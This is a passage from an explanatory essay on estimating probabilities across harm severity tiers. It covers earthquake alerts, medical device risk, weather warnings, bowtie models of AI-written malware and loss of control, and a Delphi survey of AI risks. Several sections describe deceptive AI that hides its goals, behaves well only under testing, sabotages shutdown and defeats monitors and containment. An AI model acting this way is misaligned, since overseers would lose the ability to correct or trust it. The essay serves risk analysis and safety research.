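Which band the true toll falls in is still unclear. The government's count for both earthquakes stood at 6,509 on 24 August, and The Rio Times' *Venezuela Quake Rescuers Find Two Victims* (2026) found no later official figure on 20 November, when volunteers were still recovering bodies. Diario de Yucatán's *La cifra de muertos por los terremotos en Venezuela* (2026), a republished New York Times article, says the official count is probably a considerable undercount. Semana's *Venezuela habría ocultado miles de muertes tras los terremotos* (2026) notes that satellite images showed about 700 destroyed structures, while the authorities had at first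 reported 190 completely collapsed buildings. If the official count is right, the first report gave the correct band a higher probability than the last one did, but if more than 10,000 people died, the later reports gave the correct band a higher probability than the first.

The forecast for the Myanmar earthquake had an even wider distribution. The Asia Business Daily reported PAGER's probabilities as 6% for 100 to 1,000 deaths, 22% for 1,000 to 10,000, 35% for 10,000 to 100,000 and 36% for more than 100,000. Pacific Disaster Center's *M7.7 Myanmar Earthquake* (2025) put reported deaths at more than 3,800, within the band given a 22% chance. An outcome with that probability should happen about one time in five, so it is not evidence that the forecast was wrong. Judging such forecasts requires applying a scoring rule across many earthquakes.

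### Medical devices

Medical device manufacturers follow ISO 14971, an international standard for finding, estimating and controlling the risks of their products. The American edition, published by the medical instrumentation association AAMI (2019), also covers monitoring whether the controls work.

An annex to the standard covers splitting the probability of harm into two parts. In *Probability of Occurrence* (2023), an online discussion among regulatory specialists, one participant defines P1 as the chance that a hazardous situation occurs and P2 as the chance that it leads to harm. In another participant's example of an electrical outlet, P1 is the chance that someone fails to put the cover plate back, and P2 is the chance that a person then touches an exposed wire and gets a shock.

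An analyst can turn P2 into a conditional severity distribution by dividing it among severity levels. Elahi's *Safety Risk Management for Medical Devices* (2022) has templates with five severity levels, from negligible (at most inconvenience or temporary discomfort) to fatal, and five occurrence bands, most of which span a factor of ten. The table applies these templates to the outlet, using invented probabilities and assuming that the cover is missing in 1 of every 1,000 uses.

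| Severity | Given a missing cover | Per million uses | Occurrence band |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harm | 90% | 900 | – |
| Negligible | 6% | 60 | Occasional |
| Minor | 3% | 30 | Occasional |
| Major | 0.8% | 8 | Remote |
| Critical | 0.15% | 1.5 | Remote |
| Fatal | 0.05% | 0.5 | Improbable |

The bands have no units, so the manufacturer has to specify whether they are per use, per device or per year. Splitting a harm across tiers also makes each part look rarer than the whole. Every row from major upwards is rated "remote" or lower, but together they total 10 per million uses, which is "occasional". A manufacturer that checks each row separately could miss this, but an exceedance probability would show it.

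Analysts do not always divide harm this way. Elahi's template for analysing design failures has one severity column, which the analyst fills with a rank from 1 to 5. A formula multiplies this rank by ranks for occurrence and difficulty of detection, much as the drilling engineers multiplied their scores. One contributor to *Probability of Occurrence* sees little point in estimating P1 and P2 separately, which he calls "a lot of contortions". He recommends estimating the overall probability directly, as a range that typically spans a factor of ten.

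He has a point when both parts would be guesses. The split is more useful when different people have the evidence for each part, for example if maintenance staff know how often covers go missing and doctors know how badly shocks injure people. Anyone who estimates the risk directly still has to state which severity they mean, since in the example a shock of any severity is 200 times as likely as a fatal one.

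### Weather warnings

The Met Office, Britain's national weather service, bases its warnings on what the weather may do to people, such as flooding homes or cutting off power, and not only on wind speed or rainfall. Forecasters place each warning on a four-by-four grid of likelihood and impact, and its position determines whether the warning is yellow, amber or red. In February 2022, they issued red warnings for wind during Storm Eunice because they considered dangerous impacts very likely.

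A yellow warning is harder to interpret because it can mean either that minor disruption is likely or that severe disruption is possible but unlikely. The grid published with the warning shows which meaning applies, but like a risk matrix, it marks only one cell and does not give a probability for each level of impact.

Forecasters can estimate such probabilities for the weather itself by running a computer model many times from slightly different starting conditions. If 12 of 40 runs produce damaging gusts, the estimated chance is about 30%. Estimating the harm from those gusts takes more judgement, because it depends on factors such as whether the storm arrives during rush hour or while trees are in leaf.

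### The data behind the probabilities

Jaiswal and Wald fitted their fatality rates to deaths from earthquakes between 1973 and 2007. They pooled data from countries with similar vulnerability because only a few dozen countries had experienced four or more fatal earthquakes since 1973, according to *Estimating Casualties for Large Earthquakes Worldwide Using an Empirical Approach* (2009).

They can also compare the estimates with what happened. Jaiswal (2026), in *PAGER 2.0*, counts 10,513 final alerts between September 2010 and December 2025: 10,063 green, 333 yellow, 72 orange and 45 red. He reports 95% accuracy, mainly in separating earthquakes with little or no impact from consequential ones. But about 96% of the alerts were green, so this figure is weak evidence of how well PAGER divides probability among the highest bands, where there are far fewer cases. Jaiswal also reports greater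 uncertainty about economic losses, partly because authoritative figures are scarce.

Device manufacturers can count complaints and injuries and compare them with the number of devices in use. They must report certain incidents to the US regulator, according to Elahi's glossary, and Casus Consulting describes how they use such reports to check their original risk estimates. These records are less helpful for a new device or an unfamiliar fault, and ISO's (2020) guidance on the standard has a separate clause on risks whose probability manufacturers cannot estimate. Weather forecasters are in a stronger position because they learn the actual weather within days.

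AI risk has no comparable record of severe events. To produce a PAGER-style alert for malicious software written with AI, analysts would need data on losses from many past releases, a count of the vulnerable computers, and an early measurement that predicts harm as reliably as shaking does. The relationship between these quantities would also need to stay stable. A brick house that was vulnerable in 1990 is probably still vulnerable, but a new AI model or a security patch can change the harm from a software release within weeks, and attackers adapt to defences.

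Counting cases would be especially slow for the catastrophic tier. If the true chance of catastrophe were 14% per release, analysts would still have about a 5% chance of seeing none in 20 releases. To rule out a chance above 1% with 95% confidence, they would need about 300 releases without a catastrophe, which would take 1,500 years at the rate in the example. An estimate of 1% would therefore have to come from an analysis of how a release could turn into a catastrophe, or from expert judgement.

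## Bowtie analysis and the chances of each outcome

Analysts can't estimate the chance of a catastrophic software release by counting past ones, but they can break the path to a catastrophe into steps and estimate the probability of each. Bowtie analysis is a common way to do this. It is named for the shape of its diagram, in which several causes lead to one central event, which in turn leads to several outcomes.

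### Drawing the diagram

The analyst starts in the middle with the top event, when people lose control of a hazard. For the malicious software, the hazard is an AI model that can write it, and the top event is its release on the internet.

The causes go on the left. Suppose there are two: criminals get a public AI service to write the software, or they steal a model without safeguards and use that. Preventive barriers stand between each cause and the top event. The AI service's provider trains its model to refuse such requests and monitors accounts so it can close suspicious ones. The developer's only barrier against theft is its access controls.

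The consequences go on the right, behind mitigating barriers, which limit the harm after a release. Security software may detect the program early. If it spreads anyway, engineers can issue an emergency patch, firms can restore their computers from backups, and banks and power companies can disconnect their critical networks.

The severity figures depend on where the analyst puts the top event. If she moved it back to when the model writes the software, some outcomes would be programs that nobody releases. The conditional severity distribution would then look milder, although the danger would be the same.

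### Adding the probabilities

So far the diagram shows which barriers exist but not how often they work. To put numbers on it, analysts treat the left side as a fault tree and the right side as an event tree. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) includes this combination in its review of methods for AI. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) trace the first large-scale use of both trees to the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American analysis of nuclear accidents.

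A fault tree works backwards from the top event through logic gates. An AND gate requires all of its inputs to happen, while an OR gate requires only one. For a release through the public service, criminals must try, the model must fail to refuse and the monitoring must miss them. Each barrier has a probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it fails when it is needed. Some invented figures give:

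- public service: 20 attempts a year × 10% × 5% = 0.1 releases a year
- stolen model: 0.5 attempts a year × 20% = 0.1 releases a year

Either route is enough to cause a release, so the analyst adds their frequencies to get 0.2 releases a year, the rate in the earlier examples. If a and b were the probabilities of two independent causes instead of frequencies, the chance of at least one would be 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), because adding them would double-count the cases in which both happen.

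An event tree runs forwards from the release and splits at each barrier, depending on whether the barrier works or fails. The analyst multiplies the probabilities along each branch and assigns its end state to a tier.

| After the release | Calculation | Probability | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security software detects it early | 50% | 50% | Minor |
| It spreads, but the patch is in time and backups work | 50% × 80% × 50% | 20% | Minor |
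| It spreads, the patch is in time, but backups fail | 50% × 80% × 50% | 20% | Substantial |
| It spreads, the patch is late, but critical networks disconnect | 50% × 20% × 90% | 9% | Severe |
| It spreads, the patch is late and critical networks stay connected | 50% × 20% × 10% | 1% | Catastrophic |

The two minor end states add up to 70%, which completes the distribution from the earlier sections. A critic can now see where each number comes from. If she thinks critical networks would fail to disconnect 20% of the time instead of 10%, the severe tier falls to 8%, the catastrophic tier rises to 2%, and the others stay the same. The $50 million safeguard in the earlier example could work by cutting this failure rate from 10% to 9%, which an engineer may find easier to judge than the chance of catastrophe. Cockshott (2005) called bowtie diagrams with probabilities "probability bow-ties".

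### End states that overlap

The probabilities form a distribution only if the end states are mutually exclusive and exhaustive, meaning that every release ends in exactly one of them. An event tree meets this condition if the branches at each split cover every possibility and their probabilities add up to 100%.

Many bowties instead list consequences side by side, each behind its own barriers. One line might lead to "office computers infected" and another to "banks shut down". A release that shuts down banks will almost certainly infect office computers too, so the probabilities of the two consequences can add up to more than 100%.

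*ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021) uses bowties to estimate the risk to a self-driving vehicle while it is moving. It treats each consequence as independent of the others, which is reasonable for estimating how often each one happens, but a distribution over severity tiers would have to count only the worst consequence of each top event.

Their method also gives every event a single severity class. In their example, the top event is a car approaching an obstacle too fast, classed as minor, and the only consequence is a collision, classed as catastrophic. But a collision can dent a bumper or kill someone, so the single class at the end of a branch, like a cell in a risk matrix, can cover outcomes of very different severity. The analyst can add branches, such as for different impact speeds, or divide the end state's probability among several tiers.

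### Barriers that fail together

Multiplying failure probabilities assumes that the barriers are independent. Ferdous, Khan and colleagues note in *Analyzing system safety and risks under uncertainty using a bow-tie diagram* that quantified bowties inherit this assumption from fault trees and event trees, along with the assumption that analysts know each probability exactly.

Suppose that expert groups are behind 10% of software releases and that they are much better than other attackers at getting past every barrier.

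| Barrier | Fails against experts | Fails against others | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early detection | 95% | 45% | 50% |
| Emergency patch | 65% | 15% | 20% |
| Disconnecting critical networks | 55% | 5% | 10% |

The averages are the same as before, but the chance of catastrophe is not:

- experts: 95% × 65% × 55% = 34.0%
- others: 45% × 15% × 5% = 0.34%
- all releases: 10% × 34.0% + 90% × 0.34% = 3.7%

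The catastrophic tier is nearly four times as likely as it was, while the minor tier has only fallen from 70% to 68.9%. Dependence affects the worst outcomes most because they require several barriers to fail at once.

Each barrier failure is also evidence about the attacker. If early detection fails, the chance that the software came from an expert group rises from 10% to 19%, and if the patch is also late, it rises to about 50%. Critical networks then have a 30% chance of failing to disconnect, compared with 10% on average. An event tree can account for this if the analyst enters 30% at that point. Entering the average would understate the risk, because only unusually dangerous releases get that far.

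Bayesian networks are a more systematic solution. Khakzad, Khan and Amyotte (2013), in *Dynamic safety analysis of process systems by mapping bow-tie into Bayesian network*, converted bowties into Bayesian networks because bowties cannot represent conditional dependence and are hard to update. In a Bayesian network, each event or barrier is a node, with arrows running to it from the nodes that influence it. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of those nodes' states. The network for the software example would have an extra node for the attacker's skill, with arrows to all three barriers. According to the thesis *Dynamic safety analysis using advanced approaches*, the approach also allows nodes with more than two states, so severity could be a single node with one state per tier.

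Hartsell and colleagues deal with shared causes by making the failure rates depend on conditions such as weather and camera faults, and assuming independence only within each set of conditions. They could measure these rates because they had a driving simulator. For one barrier, they ran 300 scenarios and estimated its failure rate under a given condition as (failures + 1)/(trials + 2), so a barrier that never failed in 20 trials would get a rate of 1/22, or 4.5%, instead of zero. Across 600 simulated runs, their risk estimates correlated strongly with collisions.

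AI risk modellers have no simulator of this kind for society, and the number of possible dependencies grows quickly as parameters are added. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model with five parameters has 10 pairs that might be correlated, and one with ten parameters has 45. In a Bayesian network, a barrier that depends on five yes-or-no factors needs a table with 32 rows. Jackson and colleagues also report that most current AI risk models assume independence, which they consider rarely justified. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it evade detection.

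### A bowtie for loss of control

Researchers have tried to quantify a complete bowtie for loss of human control over advanced AI. Their preprint, a paper posted in June 2026 without peer review, covers the period to 2070. It has six causes:

- an AI that rapidly improves itself
- an AI that seeks power and resources
- deceptive alignment, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' goals
- values that nobody can correct any more
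- sabotage of shutdown mechanisms
- malicious use by people

The six consequences are collapse of infrastructure, economic breakdown, resource shortages, permanent lock-in of non-human values, human disempowerment or extinction, and cascading global failures. Every cause and consequence has two or three barriers.

The researchers gave each probability a low, a most likely and a high value. For deceptive alignment, these were 15%, 20% and 30%. They used triangular distributions, in which likelihood rises in a straight line from the low value to the most likely one, then falls in a straight line to the high value. Each of the 1,000 simulations drew a random value for every input, multiplied the values along each path and added the six results. The median chance of losing control was 12.8%, with a 90% interval of 11.3% to 14.4%.

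The most likely values from the preprint's appendix come close to this median:

| Cause | Base rate | Barrier failures | Path total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | 15% | 60% × 40% × 45% | 1.6% |
| Power-seeking | 18% | 50% × 55% × 40% | 2.0% |
| Deceptive alignment | 20% | 60% × 50% × 45% | 2.7% |
| Uncorrectable values | 12% | 55% × 50% × 45% | 1.5% |
| Sabotaged shutdown | 14% | 65% × 60% × 40% | 2.2% |
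| Malicious use | 10% | 45% × 55% | 2.5% |

Before rounding, the path probabilities add up to 12.4%. The simulated median is slightly higher because the ranges for several base rates extend further above the most likely value than below it. Adding the paths treats the causes as mutually exclusive. If they were independent, the total would be 11.8%, so this assumption makes little difference here.

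The evidence for the inputs is thin. The researchers note that for many barriers they had no direct quotation for the failure rate, so they inferred it. They put the failure rate for containing an AI at 50–70%, partly based on role-playing games in which one person plays an AI and tries to persuade another to let it out. They describe the result as consistent with expert estimates, but they took many of the inputs from the same experts and surveys, so the agreement is weak confirmation.

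#### The narrow interval

An interval of about three percentage points is surprisingly narrow for a forecast to 2070. This is largely because the computer drew every input independently, so high draws for some inputs tended to cancel low draws for others. The researchers describe the narrow interval as a sign of robustness under their assumptions, but it would be narrow even if all the inputs were too low.

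Their own sensitivity test shows how much this matters. With all six base rates at their low ends, the chance of losing control was 8.2%, and with all six at their high ends, it was 17.9%. This comparison slightly exaggerates the problem, since it sets the extremes of the inputs against a 90% interval. A fairer test moves the inputs together but stops at the 5th and 95th percentiles of each distribution:

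- independent draws, as published: 11.3% to 14.4%
- base rates move together, barriers fixed: 9.6% to 16.4%
- base rates and barriers all move together: 6.4% to 23.5%

The errors are probably correlated, though not perfectly. The researchers took most of the inputs from a handful of sources, and a source that is too optimistic about one barrier may well be too optimistic about the others.

#### The severity score

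The researchers also scored each consequence from 7 to 10 on a ten-point scale and reported an expected severity of 1.85, with a 90% interval of 1.75 to 1.96. In the abstract, they describe this as the severity given that control has been lost and take it as a sign that mitigation usually works.

However, the formula in the preprint multiplies each score by the probability that control is lost and the consequence follows, so the 1.85 already accounts for the 87% chance that nobody loses control. Dividing it by 12.8% to get the severity given a loss of control produces about 14, which exceeds the scale's maximum of 10.

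The appendix shows what went wrong. Given a loss of control, multiplying the barrier failures for each consequence gives these probabilities:

| Consequence | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse of infrastructure | 8 | 22.5% |
| Economic breakdown | 7 | 27.5% |
| Resource shortages | 8 | 22.5% |
| Lock-in of non-human values | 9 | 39.0% |
| Disempowerment or extinction | 10 | 22.8% |
| Cascading global failures | 10 | 27.5% |

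The probabilities of the consequences add up to 162%, so the consequences cannot be mutually exclusive, and the formula counts a disaster with several consequences once for each of them. Multiplying each probability by its score and adding the results gives 14.1. Multiplying that by the 12.8% probability of losing control gives 1.80, which is close enough to the published score of 1.85 to confirm that the published score is not conditional on losing control.

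The score's interval is also oddly narrow, with a width of 11% of the median, compared with 24% for the chance of losing control. If the score included the uncertainty about losing control, its interval should be at least as wide in relative terms. The simulation may have held that probability fixed when it calculated severity.

The same inputs can produce a proper distribution if each loss of control is counted only once, under its worst consequence. If the consequences are independent, the worst one scores 10 with a probability of 44.0%, 9 with 21.8%, 8 with 13.6% and 7 with 5.6%. That leaves a 14.9% chance that none of them happens. If independence isn't assumed, the chance of a consequence that scores 10 is between 27.5% (if the two with that score overlap as much as possible) and 50.3% (if they never happen together).

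The preprint's own inputs imply that losing control would lead to one of the two worst consequences between a quarter and half of the time. A reader who saw only "1.85 out of 10" would probably conclude that it rarely does. Averaging severity scores also causes problems, but the overlapping end states and the wrong condition are larger errors here.

### Adversaries and deceptive systems

The preprint assumes that barriers fail independently and acknowledges that correlated failures could make the risk higher. For deceptive alignment, the three barriers are training the AI to accept correction, monitoring it and inspecting its internal workings, and general techniques for keeping its goals in line with its developers'. If these fail independently, all three fail 13.5% of the time. But an AI that hides its goals would have a reason to defeat all three, so their failures could be correlated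 and the chance that all three fail could be higher.

With the same individual failure rates, all three barriers could fail together up to 45% of the time, which is the failure rate of the most reliable one. The probability of the deceptive alignment path would then rise from 2.7% to 9%. Applying the same assumption to all six paths would raise the total from 12.4% to about 38%. That total is an upper limit for those inputs, not a forecast, but it is far outside the published interval.

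*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) includes a scenario of this kind, in which an AI's goals differ from those its designers intended. The AI obeys a control action, such as a shutdown command, only when obeying does not interfere with its goals. Its goals are then a common cause of failure for every barrier that depends on its cooperation. They also make test results less informative, because an AI that recognises a test could cooperate only during the test. The experts at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe raised a similar concern about AI models that can tell when someone is evaluating them.

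Human attackers can learn from failure. In Touzet and colleagues' phishing example, the first 100 failed attempts inform the 101st, so a model that treats attempts as independent would underestimate the chance of eventual success. Repetition raises the chance of success even if attackers learn nothing. If an AI model fails to refuse 10% of harmful requests, someone who makes 20 independent requests has an 88% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9²⁰). A failure rate is therefore ambiguous until the analyst says whether a "demand" on the barrier is one request or a whole campaign.

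Attackers can also switch paths. Better access controls would reduce thefts of AI models, but some would-be thieves might turn to the public service instead, so the total would fall by less than the fault tree predicts. Defenders react too. Modellers can include these reactions in a risk model, but Jackson and colleagues warn that this adds many more parameters. The alternative is to keep the model simple and update it often, though they doubt the field has the resources to keep up.

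Loss of control may not fit a bowtie if it happens gradually. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied a hypothetical AI company that uses AI agents to write its code, and decided against using bowties. They argue that a bowtie traces harm to failed components and a clear triggering event, but people may lose control because of how working components interact. For example, a monitoring system could work as designed but take 30 minutes to raise an alarm, which may be too slow for an agent that acts quickly. Everyday shortcuts can also make safeguards less independent over time.

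Carlucci and colleagues used qualitative methods that examine how people, software and company rules control one another. These methods can find dangers that a bowtie would miss, but they do not give the probability of each severity tier. Carlucci and colleagues also doubt that anyone can yet quantify loss of control, because there is no agreed way to divide it into steps and no catastrophic case to learn from.

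### Bowties without numbers

In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) recommend bowties to AI developers for their simplicity and focus on controls. They also suspect that fault trees and event trees are too simplistic on their own for catastrophic AI risks. These views are compatible because most of what they value in a bowtie does not depend on the probabilities.

A bowtie can be useful without failure rates, because drawing it makes a team name each barrier and say what it is supposed to stop. An article in StrategicRISK (2005), a risk management magazine, suggests then asking how each control might fail and what could undermine it. It also recommends bowties for posters and training, because people who do not work on the operation can understand them. The interview guide for *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of developers who build AI agents, has each developer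 start with an empty bowtie. They place a risk from their own product in the middle, add its causes and consequences, and describe the controls the team has tried and the trade-offs involved.

A bowtie can also show dependence before anyone measures it. In the loss-of-control diagram, limits on computing power appear on three of the six paths, and so do alignment techniques. If either failed, three paths would each lose a barrier. In the software example, theft of an AI model has only one barrier, which is a reason to look for another even if nobody knows how often the first one fails.

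Rough numbers can help rank safeguards. Jackson and colleagues argue that two risk models may disagree widely about the expected damage and still agree on which measures would reduce it most. But the ranking depends on which measures the analysts test. In the loss-of-control preprint, alignment techniques had the largest effect of any group of barriers tested, changing the result by about 10.5% of its value in either direction. The researchers did not test limits on computing power as a group, but the same calculation with the appendix's figures gives a change of about 11.6% for those limits, which would have ranked them first.

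## Asking experts for probabilities over tiers

Most of the failure rates in a bowtie for AI risk would have to come from expert judgement. Researchers can also skip the diagram and ask experts directly how probable each severity tier is. This is quicker, and it works for harms that nobody knows how to divide into steps. But a critic who doubts the answer has no intermediate numbers to check.

### Dividing 100 points

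A simple method is to give each expert 100 points to divide among the tiers, so that every answer is a distribution. In an invented example, two experts assess the harm that malicious software written with AI will do over the next five years:

| | Negligible | Minor | Substantial | Severe | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security engineer | 5 | 20 | 60 | 14 | 1 |
| Economist | 10 | 15 | 35 | 20 | 20 |

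If the economist and the engineer had to choose the most likely tier, both would say "substantial" and would appear to agree. But the points show that the economist thinks a catastrophe is 20 times as likely as the engineer does.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used this method to compare 24 AI risks. They argue that asking for a single category hides each expert's uncertainty and how experts differ in the range of harm they expect.

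According to MIT FutureTech, which led the study, experts had to say how likely each level of harm was "to occur from" the named risk over the next five years. If a risk could cause several types of harm, they had to use the highest severity level. Their answers resemble a worst-harm distribution, with the chance of no harm included in the negligible tier. However, the wording doesn't specify whether "harm" means the worst single event or the total over five years, and the experts' comments suggest that they read it in different ways.

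### A Delphi study of 24 AI risks

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see how others answered and why, and can then change their answers. Anonymity makes it harder for people to defer to a senior colleague. Sharing reasons can also clear up disagreements that come only from misunderstanding a definition.

The panel had 272 experts from 37 countries. To qualify, they needed at least two years in a relevant job or at least three substantive contributions to research on AI risk or governance. Each expert rated severity only for risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

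The rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. The survey filled in each expert's earlier answers, so anyone who changed nothing kept the same distribution. By the last round, experts rating AI misalignment (AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones) could read a dozen comments from their colleagues and an AI-generated summary of those comments.

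The researchers chose a five-year horizon because it was short enough for experts to use current trends and long enough for AI capabilities to change substantially. Experts gave one distribution for each of two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices and add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

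The table gives the mean probability of catastrophic harm for six of the risks. The catastrophic tier starts at more than a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation.

| Risk | Experts in the field | Business as usual | 95% interval | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
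| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | 125 | about 17% | – | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | – |

"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers the deliberate use of AI to cause harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from what an AI model can do, whether through misuse, misalignment or accident. An AI model that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong in either, so adding the two categories' probabilities would count some catastrophes twice.

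Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. The chance that at least one of the 18 will end in catastrophe also depends on how much the catastrophes overlap. If each had exactly a 10% chance and they were independent, the combined chance would be 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸). If they overlapped as much as possible, it could be as low as 21.5%, the figure for the most likely one. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about this combined chance, and they warn that catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated.

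#### The other four tiers

Saeri and colleagues chart the full distributions, but the averages they report also limit how probability can be spread over the tiers below catastrophic. With the tiers numbered from 1 to 5, the average for dangerous capabilities was 3.49. The catastrophic tier held 21.5% of the probability, so it contributes 5 × 0.215 = 1.075 to that average. The remaining 78.5% contributes the other 2.415, so it averages about 3.1, close to "substantial".

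The two lowest tiers can therefore have a combined probability of at most about 36%, which happens when minor harm has a probability of 36%, severe harm has 42%, and negligible and substantial harm have none. The panel's mean chance of substantial harm or worse was therefore at least about 64%. Weapons and cyberattacks had the same average tier and almost the same chance of catastrophe, so nearly the same limits apply. The researchers conclude that experts were more uncertain about how large the harm would be than about whether it would occur.

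#### The effect of mitigations

Experts put the chance of catastrophe lower with mitigations, by about 10 percentage points for dangerous capabilities, 9 for weapons and cyberattacks, and 8 for misalignment. Even then, they gave all 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. Their average severity estimate also fell for every risk, too consistently for random variation to be a plausible explanation.

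That consistency is evidence of what experts expect, but not evidence that the mitigations would work. The researchers kept the description of the mitigations short, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. The experts' comments support this. One expert on misalignment expected much of the improvement to come from slower AI progress and rules that force developers to adopt basic security. For cyberattacks, another thought the pragmatic answer was for all sides to have the same AI capabilities, a policy that a government could hardly pursue alongside the first.

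Experts may also have assumed that they were expected to give a lower number when asked about mitigations. One participant wondered how much of the change came from a habit of adjusting estimates by round numbers, such as 5 or 10 points.

### What an average hides

Every percentage in the table is an average of answers from many experts, who divided points among the tiers and did not have to choose just one. MIT's *Delphi findings*, a guide to the study's charts, instead describes the catastrophic figure as the percentage of experts "who chose Catastrophic".

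If every expert on a panel gives a catastrophe a 20% chance, the average is the same as if half say 0% and half say 40%. An official who has to act today and doesn't know which half is right could reasonably use 20% in both cases. But with the split panel, settling the disagreement could move her estimate to 0% or 40%, so it might be worth paying for research into why the experts disagree before she commits to an expensive policy.

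The 95% intervals do not show such a split. Saeri and colleagues calculated them by bootstrapping, in which a computer draws thousands of imaginary panels at random from the real answers, finds the mean of each, and takes the range containing the middle 95% of those means. The interval therefore shows how much the mean might change with a different set of similar experts, not how much the experts disagree. For a split panel of 120, it would run from about 16% to 24%, and no expert's answer would fall in that range. With 12,000 experts split the same way, it would be less than one percentage point wide.

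However, the width of an interval can be used to estimate the spread of opinion. A 95% interval for a mean is about 3.92 × s/√n wide, where n is the number of experts and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how far individual answers typically lie from the mean. The interval for dangerous capabilities is 9.5 points wide, so:

s ≈ 9.5 × √120 / 3.92 ≈ 27 points

If only 79% of the 120 experts were still answering in the last round, in line with the panel as a whole, s would be about 24 points. The same calculation for weapons and cyberattacks gives 26 to 29 points. The real experts therefore seem to have disagreed even more than the hypothetical panel split between 0% and 40%, for which s is 20 points.

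Probabilities can't be below zero, so a spread this large around a mean of 21.5% must come partly from some very high answers. Suppose 60% of experts say 5%, 25% say 30% and 15% say 75%. The mean is about 22% and the standard deviation is about 25 points, close to the real figures, even though most of the experts say 5%. Without the most worried 15%, the mean would fall to about 12%. The real answers may follow a different pattern, but Saeri and colleagues report that experts diverged sharply over how much probability to give to catastrophe. They found more disagreement about risks with no historical record, including misalignment and dangerous capabilities, than about risks such as cybercrime.

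#### Different readings of the question

Some of this disagreement may come from experts interpreting the question differently, rather than expecting different futures. One expert commented that cyberattacks involving AI already cost far more than $20 billion a year, which is the $100 billion catastrophic threshold spread over five years. On that reading, a catastrophe is already under way. Another pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year lost their jobs for a year, the losses would reach the catastrophic tier, even if AI benefited society overall.

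An expert who pictured a single disaster, such as an engineered virus escaping from a laboratory, would probably give a much lower number. The average of these answers is not an estimate for either version of the question. Participants could notice such differences during the Delphi rounds, but the comments just described come from the later rounds, so some of the differences evidently remained.

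#### Other ways to combine the answers

The median, or middle answer, is less sensitive than the average to a few extreme answers. In the example above, it would be 5%. But the medians for the five tiers may not add up to 100%. If three experts are each certain of a different tier, the median for every tier is zero. Averages always add up to 100%, which is a good reason to use them here.

Another method is to take the geometric mean of the experts' odds. If two experts say 2% and 40%, their odds are about 0.020 and 0.667. The square root of the product is 0.117, or a probability of about 10%, which is half the ordinary average of 21%. This method gives more influence than the ordinary average does to someone who is confident that an event is very unlikely, and a single answer of 0% makes the result 0% even if the other experts think the event is likely. Since the choice of method alone could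 halve the reported chance of catastrophe, it helps if researchers publish the individual answers, or at least the median and a few percentiles, alongside the mean.

### The pull towards equal shares

An expert who has no idea how to divide 100 points among five tiers might start with 20 for each and then adjust. People tend to spread probability evenly over whatever categories they see and adjust too little, so their answers depend partly on the choice of categories. Fox and Clemen (2005) called this bias partition dependence in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*.

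With five tiers, the bias would pull each probability towards 20%. The panel as a whole clearly did more than divide the points evenly, even though its figures for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks are both suspiciously close to 20%. An even split would give an average tier of 3.0, and the average for both risks was 3.49. Individual answers also varied widely, and one expert gave only 0.1% each to negligible and minor harm from disinformation.

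A weaker pull is still possible. Suppose each answer is a weighted average, with 75% of the weight on what the expert would say after careful thought and 25% on an equal share:

reported probability = 0.75 × considered probability + 0.25 × 20%

The 25% is an invented figure, but it shows which results would be most vulnerable:

- a reported 21.5% would correspond to a considered 22.0%
- a reported 12% would correspond to 9.3%
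- a reported 10% would correspond to 6.7%
- a reported 5% would correspond to 0%

The highest figures would barely change because they are already close to 20%. The finding that every risk keeps at least a 5% chance of catastrophe after mitigation is much less secure, since a panel that saw no chance of catastrophe could produce that number. The bias would also make mitigations look less effective than experts believe they are, because it would pull the answers for both scenarios towards the same point.

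#### An experiment with different tiers

Every expert divided points among the same five tiers, so the study cannot show whether their answers drifted towards an even split of 20% per tier. An expert who believes the chance of catastrophe is 12.5% and reports it accurately gives the same answer as one who believes it is 10% but drifts up to 12.5%.

To tell them apart, researchers could randomly assign experts to different sets of tiers while keeping the definition of "catastrophic" the same. The table shows what they would find if the considered probability was 10% and equal shares again had a weight of 25%.

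| Options on the form | Equal share for catastrophe | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic, or less than catastrophic | 50% | 20% |
| The five tiers | 20% | 12.5% |
| Eight tiers, with the lower four split into seven | 12.5% | 10.6% |
| Seven tiers, with the catastrophic one split into three | 42.9% | 18.2% |

If experts were immune to the bias, all the groups would give about 10%. Splitting the catastrophic tier is the least reliable test of this, because reading about three kinds of catastrophe might remind experts of possibilities they had overlooked, which would be a good reason to raise their estimates.

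The experiment would need about 175 experts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 12.5% and 20%, if individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 points. No risk in the Delphi study had that many raters in total. Asking each expert about several risks would help, though not as much as recruiting more people, because someone who is pessimistic about one risk is likely to be pessimistic about others.

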